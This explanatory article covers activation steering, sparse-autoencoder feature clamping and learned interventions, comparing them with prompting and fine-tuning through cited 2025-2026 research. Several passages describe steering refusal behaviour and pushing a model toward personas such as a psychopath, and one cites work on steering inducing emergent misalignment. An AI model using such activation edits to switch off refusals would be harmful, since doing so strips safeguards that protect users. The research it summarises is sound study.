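# Fine-grained control of language models through interpretability, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

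## What prompting, fine-tuning and steering each change inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. People have mostly used prompting and fine-tuning to make a model behave in a particular way, such as writing formally or refusing dangerous requests. Prompting means putting instructions or examples in the text the model receives. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

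Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these networks, has added another tool. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can see every intermediate number it computes and overwrite those numbers during the computation, which researchers call steering. Steering could allow finer control. If some pattern in the numbers corresponds to formality, an operator might increase formality by a chosen amount and leave everything else alone. Steering is still much less common than prompting or fine-tuning. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of the main computational linguistics conferences and of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They found 188 papers on steering in 2025, up from 3 in 2020, compared with 1,795 on prompting.

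Whether steering can replace or improve on prompting and fine-tuning depends a good deal on what each method changes inside a model, which is easiest to see by following one token through it.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the input "How can I make a cake?", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that this list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. A mid-sized model might use 4,096.

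At the token "cake", those 4,096 numbers then travel up through the layers as a running total, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and a part known as the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between tokens: at "cake" it can read from the stream at "make" and add what it finds to the stream at "cake". The MLP works on each token separately. It reads the stream, computes a longer list of intermediate values (its neurons, typically some 16,000 for a stream of this width) and adds a result back. Neither part overwrites the stream. The value at any depth is therefore a plain sum:

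stream after layer ℓ = starting list + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

Researchers usually use "activation" to mean that value at a given layer and token. It is a list of 4,096 numbers, and so a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk so much about directions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities, picks the next token from them, appends it to the text and starts again.

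Two properties of this design matter for control. First, layers only add to the stream, so whatever enters it stays there until a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A change in the middle of the network therefore reaches every later layer. Second, attention at each word draws only on that word and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the model computes exactly the same activation at "bar" because the words that would settle its meaning come later.

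### Where each method acts

Prompting adds tokens to the input. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example of a prompt meant to control content, in which a sentence asking for references to programming constructs and data structures in every answer is placed before "How can I make a cake?" The weights and the starting list of numbers for "cake" stay the same, but the attention parts can now also read from the added sentence, so the stream at "cake" changes in layer after layer. A prompt therefore also changes activations, but indirectly and by a different amount at every token, which is why *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a kind of steering with token-specific interventions. The person writing the prompt cannot choose those changes, because they result from what the model learned in training about responding to such sentences.

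Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices in the model's layers and leaves the input text unchanged. For each weight, the training procedure calculates whether a slight increase would make the example responses more or less probable, moves the weight a little in the direction that makes them more probable, and repeats this over many examples. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8, a common setting, freezes about 16.8 million numbers and trains 65,536. With either method, the change applies to every input the model later receives, including inputs unrelated to the training examples.

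Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the text and weights unchanged. A few lines of extra code intercept the activation at a chosen layer, change it, and let the computation continue from the new value. The operator chooses the layer, the tokens to act on, and the size of the change, and practice varies on all three. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen intervene at every token, including the marker that opens the text, while *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes intervening on the whole prompt but only on the first several tokens of the answer.

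A model is a function that computes an output from an input x and weights θ. Prompting changes x, fine-tuning changes θ, and steering changes an intermediate value that the function computes. Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing a different starting point in it, and steering to deflecting something already rolling through it. The analogy is fair, but the deflection need not be small, since a large enough change in the middle of the network can ruin the output as thoroughly as bad training can.

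### Steering vectors from a difference in means

The hard part of steering is knowing what to add. The simplest recipe needs two sets of texts, one showing the trait of interest and one not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The steering vector v is as long as the activation itself. To steer, one multiplies it by a steering strength α and adds it:

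h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation that the model would otherwise have had, and h′ the one it continues from.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two texts with the trait produce (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two texts without it produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and their difference is v = (3, −1). If a new text produces (2, 2), steering with a strength of 0.5 adds (1.5, −0.5). The model then continues from (3.5, 1.5), which is nearer to the examples with the trait. A negative strength would move the activation in the opposite direction.

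The same vector can serve as a probe, a small classifier that detects whether a concept is present in an activation. Multiplying each activation by v, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives a score. The texts with the trait score 8 and 14, and those without it score 2 and 0. The new text scores 4 before steering and 9 after.

The toy example also shows how the recipe can go wrong. The −1 in v comes entirely from the text at (1, 3), which happened to have a high second coordinate. If that coordinate tracked text length and had no connection with the trait, steering would change length too, because one of the four examples was long. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about real models: even when a concept has its own direction, a vector estimated from a limited set of contrasting texts can pick up other things that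 happened to vary with the concept. More examples help when the overlap is a sampling accident, but not when the trait and the unwanted feature always occur together in the data.

In practice the sets are small. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling models, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Another language model wrote the examples with the concept. *AXBENCH* also rescaled each vector to length one before choosing a strength. This step is common but not universal, so strengths from different papers may not be directly comparable. In the example above, v has a length of about 3.16, so a strength of 0.5 on the raw vector equals about 1.58 on the rescaled one.

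Researchers vary this method in several ways. Some use the direction along which the activations of the positive examples vary most. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* runs a fine-tuned model and the original on identical prompts and averages the differences between their activations, so the vector captures part of what the fine-tuning did. Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding it, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along v. In the example, this turns (2, 2) into (0.8, 2.4), which scores zero on the probe. Removal has no strength to set, and it doesn't change an activation that has nothing along v.

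### Sparse autoencoders and the clamping of a feature

A difference in means requires someone to name the trait in advance and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are instead meant to list everything a layer represents, and people name the entries afterwards.

A long list is to be expected because the stream has to carry information from far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks fit more concepts into the stream by representing them as directions that are almost at right angles. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but vastly more that are nearly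 so. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few of them are present at once.

An SAE is a second, separate network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a score for each of a large number of features:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features can be fully off. The decoder then attempts to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum, in which each feature contributes its own fixed direction dᵢ:

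x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training an SAE minimizes two penalties together, one on the squared distance between x and x̂ and the other on total feature activity. The second penalty produces sparsity because it favors explaining each activation with a few features that fit it well. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. People, or more often other language models, label each feature later by looking at the texts that activate it.

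Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token. Some features responded to famous landmarks, errors in code or flattery, and many responded to the same idea in different languages. However, about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the SAEs' reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

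That unexplained part determines how one steers with a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Templeton and colleagues, set out the procedure. First compute the reconstruction x̂ and keep the error e = x − x̂. Then set the score of the chosen feature to a fixed value α, leaving every other score as it was; this is the clamping. Finally run the decoder on the edited scores and add e back:

x′ = x̂(edited scores) + e

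Suppose the activation is again (2, 2), and the SAE assigns 1.5 to feature 1, with direction (1, 0), and 1.8 to feature 2, with direction (0, 1). The reconstruction is (1.5, 1.8) and the error is (0.5, 0.2). Clamping feature 1 to 4 gives (4, 1.8), and adding the error gives (4.5, 2), which differs from the original activation only in the first coordinate. If the researcher didn't add the error back, the model would continue from (4, 1.8), and whatever the SAE failed to capture would be lost from the stream at every token, even if it had nothing to do with the feature.

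Because the decoder only adds things up, everything except the clamped feature cancels, and the whole procedure comes down to

x′ = x + (α − f(x))d

where f(x) is the feature's score before the intervention and d its direction. So clamping is ordinary steering with a strength that adjusts itself to the token. Where the feature is off, the full push arrives. Where it is already near α, hardly anything changes. Clamping to zero takes the feature out where it was active and does nothing elsewhere, which makes it an attractive way to suppress something. Wu and colleagues did not clamp in their main comparison. They added the feature's direction with a constant strength, as one would with a difference in means.

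Researchers find how strongly to set a feature by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues often had to clamp features beyond their range on ordinary text to change the model's behaviour noticeably, but extreme values produced nonsense. Their most famous example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, later became the basis of a public demonstration.

### Learned interventions

Training can also find a vector that works, without a search for a meaningful direction. Wu and colleagues include one such method, the supervised steering vector, which uses the same formula of an activation plus a vector w. The numbers in w are trained as weights are in fine-tuning, through repeated small changes that make the desired responses more probable, while the model's own weights stay frozen. More elaborate versions, called representation fine-tuning or ReFT, train a small function that changes the activation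 at selected layers and tokens in a way that depends on the activation itself.

The difference in means measures how a model's activations already differ between two kinds of text, without reference to any desired output. Methods that train a vector instead look for any direction that makes certain responses likely. That direction may match the one in which the model represents the concept, or it may exploit a quirk in later layers, and training doesn't favor either. Adding a fixed vector at every token of one layer is the same calculation as giving that layer an extra bias term, and few people would call training a bias term interpretability. Only the location of the change and its small size remain interpretable.

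The loss is a matter of degree, since a difference in means can also carry a misleading label. Wu and colleagues tried to recover some of what was lost with ReFT-r1, a variant that uses the same vector to detect a concept and to steer the model. During training, the method computes the vector's detection score like that of an SAE feature, then adds the vector to the residual stream with a strength set by the average of the highest scores in the text. A vector that raised the probability of the right responses but was unrelated to the activations on those texts would get low scores and so be added with little strength. This ties the vector to something the model represents, though it does not prove that the model uses that representation.

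### The assumption that concepts are directions

Underneath all of this lies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes concepts as directions in its activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version: each concept Cᵢ has a vector cᵢ, and the activation is the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present,

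h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If this were exactly true and the vectors did not overlap, steering by adding more of c₁ would strengthen only the first concept.

There is a good deal of evidence that something like the linear representation hypothesis holds for many concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists findings of linear structure for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, the latitude and longitude of places, and much else. One case shows how easily such structure can be missed. Researchers trained a small model on move records from the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its activations. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their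 color, which a human observer would have tried first.

The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature the network uses has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, and the counterexamples seem to justify that. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can mean "one day later". Numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral in at least three models. The link from a country to its capital tends to be linear, but the link from a company to its chief executive often is not, apparently because countries and their capitals occur together far more often in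 the training text.

Counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because any of them can be set aside as a concept the claim did not cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset, so that it can be shown to be false. They also want each claim to specify whether the information is merely present in an activation or is used by later layers. A probe that reads a concept from an activation shows only that the information is present, and steering along a direction that later layers don't use would have no effect. Showing that they use it requires an intervention that changes the activation and checks that the output changes accordingly.

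The mathematical results that explain why linear structure should arise apply to the last layer, directly before the scores for the next token, but steering works best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model in the survey, the 15th layer was the most effective across six behaviours. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch, and people who cite the theorems to support a mid-layer steering vector are applying them beyond the layer they cover.

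Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that there is no single linear representation hypothesis. A steering vector is a displacement, a probe is a measuring rule and an SAE feature is a term in a sum, but the difference is easy to miss because a computer stores all three as lists of the same length. If the activations in the toy example are described in units that make the first coordinate ten times larger, the displacement (3, −1) must become (30, −1) to have the same effect, while the probe (3, −1) must become (0.3, −1) to give the same readings. The two lists were identical and now point in quite different directions, though the model hasn't changed. So a vector that detects a trait well is weaker evidence than it looks that adding the vector will produce the trait, and similarity scores between vectors depend on choices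 of scale that papers rarely mention.

Over 2024 and 2025, researchers lost confidence in the feature maps that SAEs produce, according to a plain-language history of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Different teams mapping the same model got different results, and features turned out vaguer than their labels, so that one supposedly about God might respond to any awe-inspiring passage. Researchers have since questioned whether the learned dictionary is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with SAE features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function,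 counting positive and negative values separately. In the reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *I Can See Everything*, some people, mainly outside interpretability, called the work a historic breakthrough, while some specialists thought it was fine. If Cammarata is right, a model's existing neurons may be the natural units to steer, and training an SAE becomes harder to justify.

A particular steering vector can still work despite these doubts. Ostermann and colleagues rely only on the claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to act on, and the success of many steering experiments supports it. But the doubts do undermine the inference from "this vector produces formality" to "this vector changes formality and nothing else", so the second claim has to be tested separately for every vector.

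### Criteria for a comparison

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging methods of adapting a model. A method is reliable if the model behaves stably when an input is repeated or slightly varied. It generalizes if its effect carries over to settings that the adaptation did not cover, and it is specific if it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. The other criteria are the computing power needed, the amount of data needed, composability (whether several adaptations work together), usability and reversibility. In the table, a plus marks a strength commonly demonstrated in the literature, a minus marks a limitation regularly reported there, and a zero marks mixed or thin evidence.

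| | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference in means | Learned interventions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Computing cost | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
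| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

These ratings are judgements based on other people's papers, and Ostermann and colleagues call them indicative. They also don't measure how well a method works, so two methods could get the same ratings even if one succeeds twice as often. The criteria also differ slightly between methods. Prompting gets a zero for reliability because its results shift with the wording. Difference in means gets a plus for reliability based on tests with inputs like those that produced the vector, while its trouble with changed prompts counts against it only under generalization.

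The reversibility row is the least contentious. A prompt or steering vector stops acting on the model as soon as the operator stops supplying it, and the operator can also remove LoRA's extra matrices. The minus for full fine-tuning is a little harsh, since anyone who kept the original weights can reload them. But reloading billions of weights is impractical for switching a behaviour on for one request and off for the next.

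Steering is local in the sense that it changes one place in the network, but its effects on behaviour may not be local, because every later layer reads from the residual stream. The plus for specificity rests partly on a study in which steering lowered scores by 2–4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge that would not detect a change in tone or in willingness to refuse. The same paper lists entangled representations and unintended side effects among the open problems of steering.

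The methods differ by orders of magnitude in how many parameters they change. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model can alter all 8 billion. LoRA trains tens of thousands of parameters for each matrix it adjusts, and Ostermann and colleagues report that ReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer than LoRA. A difference-in-means vector changes no weights and contains 4,096 numbers if the model's residual stream is 4,096 wide. A single SAE feature is about as small, but it comes from a much larger dictionary. With a million features on the same stream, the encoder and decoder together contain about 8.2 billion numbers, slightly more than the model itself.

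Data requirements follow a similar pattern. A steering vector can be computed from as few as two pairs of prompts, although evidence cited by Ostermann and colleagues suggests that a stable one takes 80 to 100 pairs and that more add little. LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but usually needs about as many examples. SAEs commonly train on 8 billion activations or more. Those activations need no labels, and one SAE dictionary can be used for any number of concepts, so comparing an SAE with a single steering vector somewhat overstates the vector's advantage.

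For many users, the choice of method depends first on access, which is not among the eight criteria. Prompting requires only the ability to send text. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a provider who will run the training for the customer. Steering requires reading and writing activations while the model runs, which is simple with downloaded weights but impossible through an interface that only accepts and returns text. Without that access, customers can steer only if the provider offers a steering control.

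## Theory: when steering can do the work of a prompt or of fine-tuning

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all change the activations that later layers read. If two of these methods produced the same final activations, the model would write the same text with either, and choosing between them would be a matter of convenience. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 work out when this can happen. Their exact results cover small parts of a model, such as one attention head or one layer. For whole models, researchers have had to train steering vectors and compare test scores.

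### Prompts as temporary weight changes

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt affects a transformer layer in the same way as a small edit to the layer's weights. Let a be the output of the attention part at some token when the prompt is missing, and a + δ the output when the prompt is there. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. With the prompt, this gives W(a + δ). Without the prompt, the layer gets the same result if one adds to W the matrix

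ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW times a is exactly Wδ. Suppose a is (2, 0), the prompt turns it into (2, 1), and W leaves its input unchanged. Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, which turns (2, 0) into (2, 1) with no prompt present. This edit has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA update, and of all the edits that would work it changes the weights least.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues account for this with a second correction, a vector added to the layer's output, which they compare to a steering vector. In their description, a prompt amounts to a weight edit plus a steering vector in every layer.

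Both a and δ differ from token to token, and so do the edit and the vector. Computing them requires first running the model with the prompt, so the result is more useful for explaining prompting than for replacing it. Dherin and colleagues do try to compress prompts with a fixed approximation, which they call a thought patch.

### One shifted token in place of an added token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether steering a token that is already in the text can have the effect of adding a new one. Their answer depends on how an attention head works. For the token it is processing, the head computes a query. For every token it can read from, it computes a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

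output = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

An extra prompt token p adds one more term to both sums. Steering adds no term, but it changes the key and the value of an existing token t, because the head computes both from t's activation. For the outputs to match, it is enough that the steered token contributes as much as t and p did together:

new weight = aₜ + aₚ

new value = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

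Suppose t has weight 1 and value 2, the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, and all other tokens together have weight 2 and value 0. With the prompt, the head outputs 20/6, or about 3.3. Without the prompt, steering has to raise t's weight to 4 and its value to 5, which again gives 20/6.

A single shift of the activation must give both the right value and the right attention weight. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a shift exists if some direction doesn't affect the head's value but does affect how well the key matches the current query. Starting from a shift that gives the right value, one can move along this direction until the weight is also right. The condition looks easy to meet, because if a head computes 128-number values from a stream of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on the value.

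The theorem holds for one head in one layer, with the query and all other activations fixed. A layer has many heads that all read the same shifted activation, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case where two heads each have a matching shift but no single shift works for both. An exact match is still sometimes possible, because errors in different heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs. A shift in one layer also changes the queries and keys in later layers, which the proof does not cover.

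Even within one head, the shift is built for one query, and the query changes with every word the model writes. The same shift still works for a new query if the difference between the two queries is perpendicular to two particular directions. With 128-number queries, that leaves 126 or 127 directions in which the query can move freely. If it moves in the others, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. Longer prompts are harder to imitate because each additional token can add another direction in which the query must not move. A prompt of 130 tokens could rule out all 128 directions, and the shift would then be certain to work only for the original query. On OLMo 3 7B, an open model, Zhu and Zhu measured errors that grew with this distance and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and of steered tokens.

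### Steering only at the start of an answer

A prompt comes before the answer, whereas most steering is applied throughout it. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested "prefix steering", which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. They used difference-in-means vectors because the theorem's shift would have to be recomputed for every input. They describe the two kinds of vector as highly correlated in the main text, but in the appendix they report only partial alignment, in one model and on one task. The theorem is better read as the motivation for these experiments than as an explanation of their results.

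The experiments covered two Qwen3 models (1.7B and 14B) and two OLMo 3 models (7B and 32B). Three tasks concerned content: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive and being polite. In the other two, the model had to solve competition mathematics problems and end with the answer in a fixed format, either inside a box command or in plain text. For each vector, Zhu and Zhu tried nine layers and several strengths on 50 examples, and kept the setting that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the model's score on a test of general ability. Another language model judged whether the answers showed the intended behaviour.

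Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and it damaged general ability less. In one example, steering only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse with no further steering. The formatting tasks are more surprising because the effect had to last through an entire worked solution. Zhu and Zhu leave open how it lasts. Later tokens might keep attending to the steered activation, or the first few words might lead the model to continue with a certain kind of answer.

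Stronger steering can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. If k tokens receive equal attention and steering hardly changes the attention weights, steering one of them at k times the strength adds as much to the head's output as steering all k. Zhu and Zhu also compared short-prefix steering with schedules that fade the steering out gradually or adjust its strength at each step. Some of these schedules gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and general ability.

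Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, which makes an instruction to use plain text less effective. If that is right, steering is most useful when the desired behaviour differs from what a model already tends to do. But the comparison gave steering an advantage, because each prompt was one or two fixed sentences, such as "Respond politely and respectfully", while every vector had dozens of settings to choose from. The refusal task also used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have got full marks, and only the separate ability test could have revealed the problem.

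### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Prompts often contain worked examples, and more examples usually have more effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare this with steering by looking only at a model's answers. They describe the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, for instance that it should answer as a narcissist or that it should answer as usual. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior, the odds before seeing any evidence, and updates it as evidence comes in. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples act as evidence and that steering changes the prior. If p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, then

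ln(p / (1 − p)) = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The other four numbers are fitted to data: b is the starting point, a sets how much steering counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. With no examples and no steering, the persona's answer has a probability of about 0.25%. It reaches 50% after 36 examples, when the square root of N is 6. Steering at strength 1 lowers the number of examples needed to 16, and steering at −1 raises it to 64. The formula therefore lets us convert steering strength into an equivalent change in the number of examples. It also shows why the same strength can have a small effect in one context and a large one in another. With no examples, steering at strength 1 raises the probability from 0.25% to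 1.8%, but after 36 examples it raises it from 50% to 88%.

Three predictions follow. The probability should trace an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, once N is rescaled by the exponent, and another as steering gets stronger. The two effects should also add up in log-odds, so we can calculate how many examples will tip the model at any given steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 examples and steered it with difference-in-means vectors. At strengths they had left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. For the tipping points, the correlation was 0.97. The tipping points are a harder test, because almost any formula that rises smoothly from zero to one would correlate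 well with probabilities that do the same.

The pattern held only over a limited range of steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Outside that range, the effect no longer increased steadily with steering strength. On another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula was also fitted to averages over many questions, each with two possible answers, so it predicts how often a steered model will give the persona's answer, but not whether its longer answers would resemble those of a prompted model. A prompt can also do things the formula doesn't cover, such as supplying a document the model has never seen.

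### Small weight updates as activation shifts

For fine-tuning, the closest comparison comes from Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They start with the gated MLP that most current models use:

GLU(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

The layer multiplies the activation h by two matrices, W_g and W_u. It applies a function φ to W_g h to get a set of gates, then multiplies each gate by the matching entry of W_u h, an operation written as ⊙. The results are the neuron values, n. The output matrix W_d then maps n to a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream.

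Steering before this layer changes h by Δh. Fine-tuning changes the three matrices by ΔW_g, ΔW_u and ΔW_d. If all these changes are small, one can ignore their squares and products, and the layer's output changes by approximately

steering: W_d [ s ⊙ (W_g Δh) + t ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

fine-tuning: W_d [ s ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + t ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + ΔW_d n

where s and t depend only on the original h and the original weights, and are the same in both lines. The terms match in form except for the last one. Fine-tuning can change how the layer writes its results into the stream, and steering before the layer has no corresponding term.

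A fixed steering vector can match a weight update on one input, but it cannot match even a very small update on every input, because the right shift depends on the activation. In a layer where the activation is a single number h, all weights are 1, and the gate lets positive numbers through unchanged, the output is h². At h = 2, raising W_g and W_u by 5% changes the output from 4 to 4.41, and so does steering h to 2.1. At h = 1, the same weight change gives about 1.10, while adding 0.1 to h gives 1.21. Matching the weight change there requires adding only 0.05.

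Adila and colleagues therefore train an adapter that computes the shift from the activation:

h′ = h + W₂ φ(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are thin matrices, as in LoRA, and φ is the identity in the main tests, so the shift is a linear function of h. The adapter is a learned intervention, much closer to ReFT than to a steering vector computed as a difference in means.

Adila and colleagues place the adapter after the whole block (attention and its MLP), where it can act on the block's full output. An adapter directly after the MLP could make up for the missing term, but in a small Llama model the MLP accounted for only 40–70% of the size of that output. The rest came from attention and from what the residual stream already carried.

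### What each method cannot express

Steering after the block and fine-tuning can still each do things the other cannot. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example. A block receives a number x and outputs (x + F(x), 0), where F is ReLU, the function used in an SAE's encoder.

Fine-tuning the output weights can rescale F(x) and copy it into the second coordinate, which gives (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)) and leaves the x in the residual stream unchanged. Steering after the block acts only on the sum x + F(x), so it can produce (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))) but cannot scale x and F(x) by different amounts.

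Neither fine-tuning nor steering alone can make the first coordinate the absolute value of x, but the two together can. For x = −2, F(x) is 0, so fine-tuning gives −2 whatever α₁ is. Steering needs β₁ = −1 to turn this −2 into 2, but for x = 2 the sum is 4, so it needs β₁ = 0.5. When both methods are used, fine-tuning changes the block to x − 2F(x), which is −2 for both inputs, and steering multiplies this by −1 to give 2.

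The example proves that the two methods differ in principle, but it is deliberately small. A real model has thousands of dimensions in which to keep x and F(x) apart, and dozens of later layers that could correct the result, so only experiments can show how much the difference matters.

### Tests against full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues compared their adapter with full fine-tuning on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using six tests of reading, common sense, science, mathematics and long-input processing. The adapter trained about 0.04% of the parameters, and its average score was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model. ReFT with the same number of trained parameters scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning.

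On average, the adapter beat LoRA, which trained about ten times as many parameters, by one to two points on the two 1B models. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter 0.9 points below it. Some gaps on individual tasks were larger. On ListOps, a test with long nested lists, the Qwen adapter was 3.1 points behind full fine-tuning.

The two other comparisons are less conclusive. After training on general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B won against GPT-4 Turbo 11.3% of the time with an adapter, 11.5% after full fine-tuning and 10.5% with the better of two LoRA versions. These differences are hardly larger than the standard errors of about half a point. The other test used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training reinforces those that score well. The adapter reached 84.7% on grade-school mathematics problems and LoRA reached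 81.5%, but the test did not include full fine-tuning.

Training an adapter and LoRA together worked poorly at first, because both learned nearly the same thing. Adila and colleagues then forced the adapter to write only in directions perpendicular to those that LoRA used. They report gains of up to 3.8 points from this, which matches a reading test where Llama 3.2 1B scored 88.5% with joint training and 84.7% with LoRA at rank 8. But LoRA at rank 16, which trains slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across nine combinations of model and test, joint training beat rank-16 LoRA in five, usually by half a point or less. It tied in one and lost in three, once by five points. The argument that the methods complement each other is sound, but so far the practical benefit looks small.

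### Large shifts

The derivation ignores squares of the changes, so it is accurate only when the changes are small. In the one-number layer, the approximation predicts that adding 0.1 to h = 2 will raise the output by 0.40, close to the true increase of 0.41. It predicts that adding 2 will raise the output by 8, but the true increase is 12. Strong steering, such as clamping an SAE feature beyond its usual range, involves large changes, so the derivation gives no reason to expect that a strongly steered model will behave like a fine-tuned one.

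The good test scores are not evidence that the theory holds for large shifts either. Making φ nonlinear hardly improved the adapter on models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, which shows that a linear function of the activation was enough for those tasks. Adila and colleagues take this as support for their first-order analysis, but a linear function can produce large shifts as easily as small ones, so the result does not show that the trained shifts were small.

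### Steering vectors trained for reasoning

Fixed vectors trained like weights are now tested mainly on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has greatly improved models' scores, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new skills or brings out existing ones. If adding one vector per layer had the same effect, that would favour the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing skills, because so few numbers seem unlikely to hold a new one.

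In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors on four models. They used two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Model | Test | Untrained | Full training | LoRA | One vector per layer |
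|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
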